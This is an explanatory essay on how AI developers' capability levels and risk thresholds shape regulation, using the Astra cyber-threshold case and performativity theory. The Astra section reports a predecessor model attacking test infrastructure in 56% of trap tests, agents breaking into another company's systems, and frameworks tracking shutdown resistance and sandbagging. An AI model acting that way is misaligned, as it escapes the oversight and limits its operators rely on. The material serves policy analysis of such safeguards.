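# How AI developers' capability levels and risk categories shape what regulators and the public treat as risk

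## The level schemes and risk thresholds that AI developers publish

AI developers, meaning the companies that train the most advanced artificial intelligence models, publish documents that sort those models by what they can do. Some rank general ability, from roughly that of an unskilled person up to something no human can match. Others identify abilities that could help to kill a great many people, such as designing a pathogen, and state what the company will do once a model has them. Both kinds of document contain a capability taxonomy, which sorts AI systems or their abilities into named kinds or ranked levels. A taxonomy whose classes are ordered, such as Level 1 to Level 5, is a level scheme. The best-known level schemes come from Google DeepMind, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models).

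Categories much like the developers' now appear in statutes, voluntary commitments and the news. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, describes the companies' safety policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. If that is right, a few firms have strongly influenced what governments and the public treat as AI risk. The main rival account is the common-cause explanation, which holds that developers and regulators list the same risks because both respond to the same experts, events or hazards. For example, a legislator who lived through COVID-19 could fear engineered viruses without any prompting from a company. Both accounts predict similar categories, so similarity alone cannot show which is right. It is more useful to compare arbitrary details that the hazard itself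 does not explain, such as an odd cut-off, a peculiar phrase or a missing category.

### Scales of general ability

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for an AI system that matches people across most intellectual work. Researchers have never agreed on where it starts. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a grid in place of a single threshold. One axis of the grid is performance. An "Emerging" system (Level 1) performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system (Level 5) outperforms everyone. Skilled adults are those who have the skill in question, so a model's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults.

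The grid also classifies systems by breadth, as either narrow (good at one task or a small set of tasks) or general, and rates each kind separately. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is rated Superhuman as a narrow system, while the ChatGPT of 2023 was rated Emerging as a general one.

To move up a level, a chatbot would have to perform at the higher level on most of a wide range of cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues described what a good benchmark for this would look like, with realistic tasks that people value and new tasks added over time, but left building it for later. So two informed people can accept every definition in the paper and still disagree about a model's level.

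The paper also has a separate autonomy scale, which runs from no AI through AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert to AI as an agent that acts on its own. Whoever deploys a system partly decides its autonomy, so a very able model can still be used as a tool. Morris and colleagues attached typical risks to each level, such as people losing their skills when AI is a tool, or misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend) when it is an agent. In their account, danger depends on both a system's ability and how much autonomy people give it, but none of the levels creates a duty for anyone.

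OpenAI's scale is looser than DeepMind's. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the company had shown its staff five stages on the way to AGI: systems that converse, systems that reason as well as a person with a doctorate, agents that act for a user over several days, innovators that help to invent things, and AI that can do the work of an entire organization. Executives placed OpenAI at the first stage and close to the second. The reported scheme included no test for moving between stages and no safeguards. It reads more like a product roadmap than a measurement, because its stages describe different kinds of work, while DeepMind's levels describe how well a system does the work. A model could therefore fit the third stage without fitting the second.

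On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, called Astra the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Unlike the talk of an AGI era, the "Critical" rating triggered safeguards, because the term comes from a safety framework. For the same reason, the prospect of that rating had already slowed work on the model for weeks.

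### Frameworks that tie abilities to safeguards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating its capability thresholds and the safeguards attached to them. A capability threshold is an ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. Similarly, a laboratory might be required to have sealed doors before it handles a certain class of virus, but with AI, nobody can be sure what a model can do until after it has been trained.

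METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares these documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists twelve developers with a published framework, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Capability thresholds come first in its list of shared components. The format has spread well beyond the companies that began it, but outsiders still most often cite the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which differ more than their common format suggests.

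Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023 and called its levels AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. As GovAI explains, that version matched levels of capability with the protections needed at each, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level. The scheme mostly no longer works this way, though many people who have seen the term "ASL-3" in the news probably think it does. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, uses the ASL labels only for protections that Anthropic already applies to existing models. For future models, Anthropic now considers a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue about the remaining risk.

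Anthropic's current policy has four thresholds, two of which concern weapons. An AI system meets the lower of these two if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It meets the higher one if it can replace the scarce world-class specialists whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a *new* weapon of that kind, with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The third threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets and enough capacity for subterfuge to make sabotage by the AI plausible. The fourth covers automated research and development, which Anthropic currently assesses only in AI research.

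For each threshold, Anthropic lists the measures it expects to take whatever its competitors do, alongside recommendations for the whole industry that it says it cannot commit to following alone. The two differ most on automated research. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security at roughly "SL4", the fourth of five grades that the research organisation RAND uses for how strong an attacker a developer's defences can withstand. For itself, it promises ambitious security research projects, full logs of its AI development, systematic checks of how its models behave, and reports with outside review. Crossing a threshold therefore does not by itself require Anthropic to stop work. Its firmest promise to delay applies only when it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

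Anthropic's staff write a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rival systems pose much the same risk, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

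Automated research is the partial exception, and it shows how hard it is to define a numerical threshold. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, provided that automation is plausibly a large part of the cause and the speedup looks likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and their methods become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two years of progress in one would then be a 9 × 9 = 81-fold gain, not an 18-fold one. Anthropic revised the wording of this threshold twice between April and July 2026.

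Earlier, in February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an older version of the research threshold. On the web page where it logs such decisions, the company conceded that it was getting harder to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed the threshold, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

OpenAI's framework is still closer to a series of ascending levels. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), under which the company released Astra, has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. "High" means that a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. "Critical" means that a model introduces a qualitatively new route to severe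 harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place even during development. The framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A model reaches the High level for biology if it gives novices with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do with 2021 tools. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it completes the whole engineering cycle itself once people connect it to laboratory equipment. Anthropic separates its two weapons thresholds at nearly the same point.

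OpenAI also explains, unusually, how it decides which dangers to track. A Tracked Category must meet five criteria: a plausible causal path to severe harm, evaluations that can measure the ability, harm of sufficient severity, an outcome that nobody could reach without advanced AI, and harm that is either immediate or impossible to remedy. The measurability criterion depends on the state of testing rather than the size of the threat, and a danger that nobody can yet measure goes into a lower tier of "Research Categories". These include a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, its deliberate underperformance in tests, and help with nuclear and radiological weapons. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to require, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

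Google DeepMind was the third of these companies to adopt a framework, in May 2024. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, is built around Critical Capability Levels, which are the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a path the company has identified. It has such levels for weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research. The April version added Tracked Capability Levels, a lower tier for significant but less than severe harm. Although the name "Cyber uplift level 1" suggests a scale, there is no level 2 above it, and the same is true for weapons and manipulation.

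Google DeepMind runs early warning evaluations on its models. For each critical level, it sets an alert threshold somewhat below the level itself, so that a model does not pass the critical level unnoticed between two rounds of testing. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff estimate how near it is to the critical level and draw up a response. If the model has reached a critical level for misuse, the company may still release it after writing a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Among other factors, the company may consider whether another company's public model can already do the same with weaker protections. The framework leaves the final decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming a person or committee. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the new governance section thin and finds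 that the company still relies on its own judgement with little external accountability.

The three companies all worry about automated AI research but measure it differently. Anthropic looks for a doubling of the pace of progress. OpenAI reserves its Critical level for a superhuman research agent, or for a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind requires only that AI-assisted progress be "substantially accelerating from historical rates". A company could plausibly cross one of these thresholds without crossing another. The differences also help in tracing influence, because a law that specified "one fifth of the time" would point to OpenAI, whereas one that merely mentioned AI speeding up AI research could have taken the idea from almost anywhere.

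The three lists are also not independent of one another. OpenAI acknowledges in footnotes that its Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's, and that its five tests draw partly on Meta's framework. Google DeepMind cites Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and an industry body, along with British government guidance on safety processes. Agreement among developers is therefore weak evidence that each identified the same hazard independently. The British guidance also shows that the companies were reading government publications.

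### One threshold from definition to safeguard

Astra is the clearest case so far of a threshold in use, because OpenAI described most of the steps as it took them. OpenAI first defined a model as Critical in cybersecurity if the model can find and exploit "zero-day" flaws (ones the software's makers do not know about) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

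In early August 2026, OpenAI's unfinished model Astra produced strong results in internal tests. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Although it had not concluded that the model was Critical, OpenAI tightened security, paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter rules, and set automated monitors to watch the model's reasoning and actions wherever it worked as an agent.

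Over the next three weeks OpenAI gathered more evidence, which it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built a chain of exploits that escaped the protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. In the operating system, it found several flaws and combined them to give an ordinary user account full control.

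On 1 September OpenAI declared the threshold met. The definition requires success against "many" critical systems and flaws of "all severity levels", and the published examples are a browser engine, a browser and an operating system. People at OpenAI had to judge whether that was enough. The examples make a strong case, and if the company erred, it erred on the side of caution.

The safeguards had to address both misuse of Astra by outsiders and unauthorised actions by Astra. Against misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more firmly. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that use tricks to get round its rules, compared with 59% for Sol, and further layers of screening back up those refusals. At first, only a small group of testers had access to the advanced cyber abilities. Against unauthorised actions, OpenAI added monitors that can stop a task midway. It also set traps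 to see whether a model given a very hard exercise would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the exercise. Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked the infrastructure in 56% of those tests, and Astra did so in none.

The threshold caused less of this slowdown than the sequence suggests, because OpenAI's agents had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test that summer. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the possible Critical rating as reasons for slowing down, and the company later attributed a two-week pause in some training specifically to the break-in. The effects of the category and the event are therefore hard to separate, even within a single company, and the common-cause explanation depends on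 this kind of overlap.

The framework's strictest clause also never applied in full. OpenAI had written that, on reaching Critical, it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on version 2, noted that no such safeguards existed in 2025. OpenAI worked out the safeguards during the weeks when Astra was only possibly Critical, and it restarted a large training run on 28 August. By the time it declared that Astra had met the threshold, it had also judged the safeguards sufficient.

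Axios described the danger in words from OpenAI's scale when it reported the August announcement. Its article *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company would slow development "as required by" its framework, and quoted a White House official who said that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. Neither remark shows that anyone outside the company judged the danger by that scale. OpenAI has since said that it will revise the framework. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said that the company was still working on a way to codify its newer practices.

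### The risk categories side by side

A risk category is a kind of threat named in a framework or law, such as cyberattack. CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; a radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Loss of control is the risk that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. None of the three frameworks has a threshold titled "loss of control", so the entries for it below list the nearest equivalents.

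All three companies have full thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's current policy has no separate threshold for cyberattack, the category that held up Astra, although the company says it deals with other risks elsewhere. Google DeepMind has a critical level for manipulation, which it marks as exploratory. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company decided to handle persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for model behaviour and limits on political campaigning.

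Harmful manipulation and loss of control both appear as headings in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) presents the document as an account of how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice for AI models. OpenAI probably took those headings from the regulators. If so, the law has also influenced how the developer categorizes risk.

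| Risk category | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds: known weapons and new ones | Tracked Category, High and Critical | Critical level and a lower tracked level, both for CBRN as a whole |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Research Category | Included under CBRN |
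| Cyberattack | No threshold of its own | Tracked Category, High and Critical | Critical level |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Threshold for automated research and development | Tracked Category, High and Critical | Two critical levels: acceleration and full automation |
| Loss of control (nearest equivalent) | Threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Research Categories, including self-replication and undermining safeguards | Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness |
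| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | Outside the framework | Critical level, exploratory |

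## How a classification can change what it describes

When OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, it both described Astra and put a set of internal rules into force. Performativity is a stronger version of this, in which using a description or model helps bring about the world it describes. The concept helps clarify what it would mean for a developer's scheme to shape what people treat as risk. It is also easy to apply too broadly, since almost any document has some effect on its readers.

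### From utterances to economic theories

The philosopher J. L. Austin coined the word "performative" for utterances that do something instead of reporting something. As the sociologist Donald MacKenzie explains in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), a person who says "I apologize" or "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" makes the apology or the bet by saying so. The words work only in the right circumstances. A shipyard worker cannot name a ship by declaring its name, as a member of the royal family can. Similarly, OpenAI's leadership could make Astra "Critical" under the company's framework by calling it that, but a journalist could not.

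Ortmann's *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?* explains why Austin later gave up the sharp contrast between doing and reporting. Even a plain statement such as "the door is open" does something, because it informs or reminds the listener. Austin therefore separated what a speaker does *in* saying something from what happens *because* the speaker said it. By convention, saying the right words makes a bet, but whether they also offend depends on the listener. In AI policy, these two kinds of effect need different evidence. Anyone can look up in OpenAI's framework what a "Critical" rating obliges the company to do. But if a legislator then drafts a bill about cyberattacks, the framework's text cannot show whether the rating was the main cause, a minor one or no cause.

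In 1998 the French sociologist Michel Callon applied Austin's idea to economics, which he said "performs, shapes and formats the economy, rather than observing how it functions". He used "economics" broadly, to include practical work such as accounting and marketing. MacKenzie found this claim too coarse and distinguished grades of performativity. Performativity is *generic* if people in the economy use a piece of economics at all, and *effective* if that use makes a difference. The celebrated use of game theory in American auctions of radio spectrum may have been performative only in the generic sense, since critics have suggested that the process would have ended much the same way without it.

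MacKenzie's strongest grade is *Barnesian* performativity, named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, in which using a theory makes the economy fit the theory better. Similarly, a printed piece of paper is money only as long as people treat it as money. The opposite effect is *counterperformativity*, in which using a description makes the world fit it less well.

These grades of performativity also apply to AI. If a legislator's aide quotes a developer's threshold in a briefing, the threshold is performative in the generic sense, but it is effective only if the resulting bill would otherwise have been different. Barnesian performativity would require more, such as companies building the products described in OpenAI's five-stage ladder because the ladder existed. A published capability test would be counterperformative if developers trained their models on it until the scores no longer reflected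 real ability.

### The options market in Chicago

MacKenzie's main case is a formula for pricing options. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike price, on or before a given date. In spring 1973, Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton published a way to calculate what an option should cost. The first modern options exchange opened in Chicago on 26 April that year. The theory and the market therefore developed together, and researchers could later compare the formula with years of recorded prices.

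The formula uses the share's current price, the strike price, the time left, the interest rate and the share's volatility, meaning how much its price will fluctuate. Traders can look up everything except future volatility, which they have to estimate. For a one-year option to buy a $100 share for $100, with interest at zero, the formula gives a price of about $8 if volatility is 20% a year and about $12 if it is 30%. Traders can also start with an option's market price and calculate the volatility that would produce it. If this option sells for $12, its "implied volatility" is about 30%.

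Mathew Gladstein, who worked for a securities firm, had hired Scholes and Merton to supply theoretical prices for opening day. He found that the options were at first selling for perhaps 30 to 40% more than those prices. He telephoned Scholes and said, "Your model is a joke." Scholes conferred with Merton and told Gladstein that the model was right, and Gladstein then asked his firm for more money to trade with. MacKenzie tells the story in his chapter of *Do Economists Make Markets?* (2007), edited by MacKenzie, Muniesa and Siu.

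Few traders could have used the mathematics on a crowded trading floor. Black sold them printed sheets of prices, at $300 a month for 100 shares, which they rolled up tightly and consulted at a glance. Traders could also use the sheets to profit from inconsistencies. Suppose two options on the same share expire on the same day but have different strike prices, and their implied volatilities are 18% and 24%. According to the model, these figures cannot both be right, because the share has only one volatility. A trader would buy the option that looked cheap and sell the one that looked expensive. Traders called this spreading, and it made the two prices consistent again.

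The economist Mark Rubinstein later tested the model by looking for these inconsistencies. He took a database of nearly all the exchange's prices from August 1976 to August 1978, left out many records he considered problematic, and found typical deviations of only about 2% in the subset he used. The model passed the test, but traders had been using it to find and remove the discrepancies that would have counted against it.

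The formula also affected people who distrusted it or had never heard of it. Investors who believed in it sold options at its prices, so sellers who thought those prices too low had to match them or lose business. Firms that guaranteed traders' debts used the model's figures to check how much risk each trader was taking. But the formula was only partly responsible for the improved fit. It assumed that trading costs nothing, and trading became much cheaper largely for unrelated reasons, such as the end of fixed stockbrokers' commissions in New York in May 1975. MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, attribute the model's success both to such changes in the market and to traders' use of the theory.

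Then, on 19 October 1987, American share prices fell by about a fifth in a day. Under the model's assumptions, the fall in share-index futures had a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>160</sup>. When Rubinstein repeated his test on prices from after the crash, options with different strike prices no longer had the same implied volatility, and the old pattern had not returned when MacKenzie wrote two decades later. Option theory may have made the crash worse. Some large investors used it for "portfolio insurance", which required them to sell as prices fell, and the main official inquiry blamed such selling for a good part of the collapse. If the inquiry was right, this was counterperformativity, though MacKenzie thinks nobody can prove it or rule it out.

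One objection is that the formula was correct and traders gradually discovered this. MacKenzie replies that if it had been the only stable way to price options, prices would not have permanently departed from it in 1987. This rules out the idea that the market had to settle on the formula, but it is a weaker reply to the milder claim that the formula suited a market with no recent experience of a crash and traders then learned from one. MacKenzie calls the evidence that spreading produced the fit between the formula and prices circumstantial.

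He also denies that authority alone could have made an arbitrary formula come true. If Black and Scholes had made an algebraic slip that doubled every price, people using their formula would have lost money until they abandoned it. So a category can be both reasonably accurate and influential. Even if evidence shows that AI could help someone make a pathogen, developers may still have helped make legislators worry about it.

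### Categories that become infrastructure

*Sorting Things Out* (1999), by Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, follows several classification schemes, including the International Classification of Diseases, which countries use to record causes of death. Once forms, databases and health budgets all rely on the same list, changing a category means changing all of them, and most users stop noticing that anyone chose the categories. The choices can be accidental. Early versions of the International Classification of Diseases had about two hundred entries because that was roughly how many would fit on the large census sheets of the time.

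Every such list also needs a residual category, "other", for whatever it does not name. This lets the clerk complete the form and makes the totals add up, but it mixes unrelated cases. A new disease may show up only as a small rise in "other", and a reader of the totals cannot tell what caused it. The same could happen with AI incident reports if the form offered only "weapons", "cyberattack" and "other".

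A classification scheme's faults usually harm the people who fit it badly. Bowker and Star's harshest example is apartheid South Africa, where officials assigned each person to a racial group, which determined where that person could live and whom they could marry. Officials sometimes put members of one family into different groups, which could make it illegal for them to live together. The people who designed the scheme suffered none of this harm. With AI, the comparable burden would fall on people injured by a harm the scheme doesn't list, or on small companies that have to test for dangers their models could not pose.

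A classification can also become outdated as technology changes. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of American export controls on "high-performance computers" in the 1990s. The rules initially set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second, and officials had to update it six times within a decade as chips improved. The review calls this "governance misspecification," meaning that the legal term no longer matches the concern behind the law. AI thresholds that describe abilities don't require a fixed number like this, but someone has to judge whether a model has the ability.

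Star had earlier asked how people share categories when they want different things. In *Institutional Ecology, "Translations" and Boundary Objects* (1989), she and James Griesemer studied an early twentieth-century zoology museum in Berkeley. The museum's scientists depended on amateur collectors, trappers and university administrators, who had their own reasons for taking part. The groups cooperated through specimens, maps and standard forms, which Star and Griesemer called boundary objects. Each group could use a boundary object in its own way, but the object was stable enough for all of them to recognise it as the same thing.

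"CBRN" could plausibly work like this in AI policy. An engineer may take it to mean a set of tests, a defence official an established portfolio of weapons, and a legislator the scope of a clause. So when the term appears in both a company's framework and a statute, this shows that the two sides can talk to each other, but not that they mean the same thing by it or that the legislator learned it from the company.

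### When the classified respond

The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping effect" for cases where classifying people changes them, and the change then forces experts to revise the classification. *The Looping Effects of Human Kinds* (1995) discusses multiple personality, a diagnosis that spread rapidly in North America in the 1970s and 1980s. Patients learned from therapists, books and television how someone with the disorder was supposed to behave, and many came to behave that way. They began to report far more personalities than earlier patients had, and psychiatrists revised their account of the disorder to match.

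Hacking contrasted people with things such as quarks, which cannot know what physicists call them. Ortmann's examples show that a classification can also change things that are unaware of it. Astronomers can reclassify Pluto without affecting it, but when people began to distinguish tame wolves from wild ones, they changed which wolves survived and bred, which eventually produced the dog. AI models are more like the wolves, because developers choose what to train into a model and what to keep out, and they may do so with their own thresholds in mind.

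Organisations can respond more deliberately. For *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed staff at American law schools about the annual rankings in the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*. Schools moved scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores and sent glossy brochures to the people who filled in the magazine's reputation survey. Some put weaker applicants into part-time programmes whose scores did not count. Earlier rankings also influenced later ones through the reputation survey, because respondents who knew little about a distant school could fall back on its previous rank.

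The schools reacted because applicants, employers and donors paid attention to the rankings. Credit ratings influence borrowers in a similar way because investors rely on them. AI capability levels are likely to have this effect only where a grade affects sales, investment, regulation or a company's freedom to release a model. Google DeepMind's 2023 levels imposed no duties at any level, so companies are less likely to change their behaviour in response to them than to a capability threshold that can delay a release.

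### Is it too easy to find performativity?

Scholars have used "performativity" for so many things that the concept risked becoming "a vague slogan", as Caliskan (2026) concedes in *How Performativity Works Across Disciplines*. *The modes of performativity* (Unal, Polillo and colleagues, 2025), which Caliskan co-wrote, reviewed 3,532 works with the word in their titles. As a remedy, it suggests asking whether a representation changed a device, an actor, another representation or a network. In AI policy, those might be a test, a company's conduct, a heading in a statute or an arrangement for sharing incident reports.

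Uskali Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, makes a more basic objection, which is to the word itself. Saying "I bet" under the right conditions *is* betting, but publishing a pricing formula is not trading. At most, it causes people to trade differently. Ortmann replies that the word is legitimate because Austin's mature theory also covers such downstream effects, but he agrees that the lines between MacKenzie's grades are blurred. When market participants start using a new model, they have already changed the market a little, so it is hard to say where generic performativity ends and effective performativity begins. Whoever is right about the word, Mäki's distinction implies that the claim that developers' schemes shaped the law is a claim about causes. The theory of performativity cannot establish it without evidence of what people did and why.

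That evidence will be harder to find for AI than it was for options. MacKenzie had a single standard formula, prices from before and after its adoption, and a test that others could repeat. He warned that his method would be hard to apply in a field where people use many rival models and often discard them. AI developers' frameworks differ from one another, and companies revise them every few months. Nobody regularly measured what regulators feared before the first frameworks appeared, either. MacKenzie also notes that even in the options market, a change towards the theory after its adoption is consistent with performativity but does not prove it.

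### A term without a shared test

"AGI" is an influential category with no agreed way to apply it. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the best-known definitions measure different things, and that more evidence about a model therefore cannot by itself settle whether it qualifies as AGI. He sorts the definitions by what they count as an achievement, such as good performance on chosen tasks, the ability to replace workers, a human-like profile of mental abilities, or skill at learning unfamiliar tasks.

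He then applies the definitions to a claim common between 2023 and 2025, that AI systems were already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on task performance could support the claim if one accepted the choice of tasks. Google DeepMind's levels placed the same systems at the lowest level, "Emerging". Tests based on human psychology found them strong on knowledge but very weak in long-term memory. On puzzles designed to require new learning, the best competition entry of 2025 solved 24% of a private set that people find easy. Models have improved greatly since then, so those assessments are out of date, but the definitions still measure different things.

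Aguilera Briones concludes that without a shared rule, companies, governments and others can put the threshold where it suits them. His clearest example is the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. Under terms announced in October 2025, some of Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until OpenAI declared AGI and a panel of independent experts verified it. Under the earlier terms, according to public reports, OpenAI could make the initial determination without such a panel. In April 2026 the companies made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones. So when OpenAI welcomed the "AGI era" that September, the phrase had much less contractual force than it might have had a year earlier.

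The contract shows that the power to declare AGI was worth bargaining over, but not that either company distorted the definition for profit. Aguilera Briones does not infer motives from who benefits. He also chose and scored the definitions himself, and nobody has yet checked whether others would score them the same way. The more useful part of his method for judging influence is asking, about any threshold, who wrote it, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, and who can change it.

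### Four tests of influence

Shared wording is the easiest sign of influence to look for. If developers' schemes influenced the rules, the rules should repeat some of the schemes' arbitrary details, perhaps even the order of levels. If the two instead had a common cause, they should agree on the broad hazards, but their wording should vary or come from an older source such as arms control, where "CBRN" was in use long before these frameworks. Dates help show who borrowed from whom, since OpenAI has probably taken headings from regulators. Even when a rule clearly borrows a developer's wording, the drafter may only have found a convenient sentence for a rule that was coming anyway.

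If developers' categories direct attention, research money, official questions and news coverage should shift soon after a developer adds a threat to its list or drops one, even though the threat itself has not changed. OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework is a chance to check this. If the common-cause explanation is right, attention should instead follow events and new evidence, such as a pandemic or a serious break-in, and similar threats should get similar attention whether or not a company has named them.

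Behaviour is a third source of evidence. Companies that take a scheme seriously might schedule their tests around its thresholds, hire specialists in the threats it names, or train a model to stay just below a level. Officials might ask only for the information that the scheme provides. If the hazard itself causes this behaviour, companies and officials without the scheme should take much the same precautions, and some should have taken them before the scheme was published. The comparison is harder when a company responds to both the scheme and the hazard, as OpenAI did before Astra's release.

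The remaining test is whether people independent of the developers arrive at the same categories. If the common-cause explanation is right, they should, at least for the gravest threats, although they may draw the lines in different places. If their lists regularly differ, the developers' categories probably reflect the developers' own choices as well as the hazards, and a law that follows the developers' list over the others is better evidence that they influenced it. Independent writers are scarce because anyone who writes about AI risk today is likely to have read the developers' frameworks. Schemes that predate the frameworks, or that come from people with different concerns, are therefore especially valuable. According to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, one group of researchers found that policymakers tended to define AI by comparison with human performance, while AI researchers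 more often defined it by what the technology does.

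## Level schemes from driving, biosafety and finance

AI capability levels are too new for anyone to know how well they will work after decades of use, but older schemes have had that test. Engineers sort driving software into six levels, American health agencies sort laboratories into four, and private firms grade bonds from triple-A downwards. Officials based rules on all three and later learned, sometimes after financial losses, what the grades left out.

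### The levels of driving automation

SAE International, an association of engineers, first published its levels in January 2014, in a standard called J3016. The levels describe how a person and a car divide the work of driving. At Level 0 the person does all of it. A Level 1 feature helps with either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature helps with both, while the driver keeps watching the road. At Level 3 the car drives itself, but a person must be ready to take over when the car prompts them. A Level 4 feature can bring the car to safety without help, but it works only in certain places or conditions. A Level 5 feature would work wherever an ordinary driver could drive.

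The SAE levels of driving automation began partly as a government scheme, though people usually call them an industry one. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute had already described five levels. In the 2021 edition of the standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, the SAE committee acknowledges that it "largely adopted" the German levels and added a sixth, for driving without limits on place or weather. The committee's members came from both industry and government, according to *SAE Levels of Driving Automation* by Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who served on it.

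The American road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had its own levels in 2013. In September 2016 the US transport department replaced them with SAE's, including the level that SAE's engineers had added to the German scheme. NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) explains that several sets of definitions were in use and that people needed one standard. The department adopted SAE's terms, but its concern about crashes did not come from SAE. The same policy opens with the 35,092 people who died on American roads in 2015, and ties 94% of crashes to human choices or errors.

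The department also used the levels to decide which vehicles its guidance covered, drawing the main line between Levels 2 and 3. Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* reported that the department expected manufacturers to classify their own systems, and that NHTSA would tell them if it disagreed. The guidance was voluntary, and the department asked states not to turn it into law.

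In 2018, WP.29, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules, adopted a reference document on automated driving with principles that "may be treated as guidelines" for new regulations (WP.29, 2018). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group for carmakers, makes the stronger claim in *Levels of Automation* that both the department and the United Nations have "adopted" the SAE system. Neither adoption required a car to meet a safety standard to earn its level.

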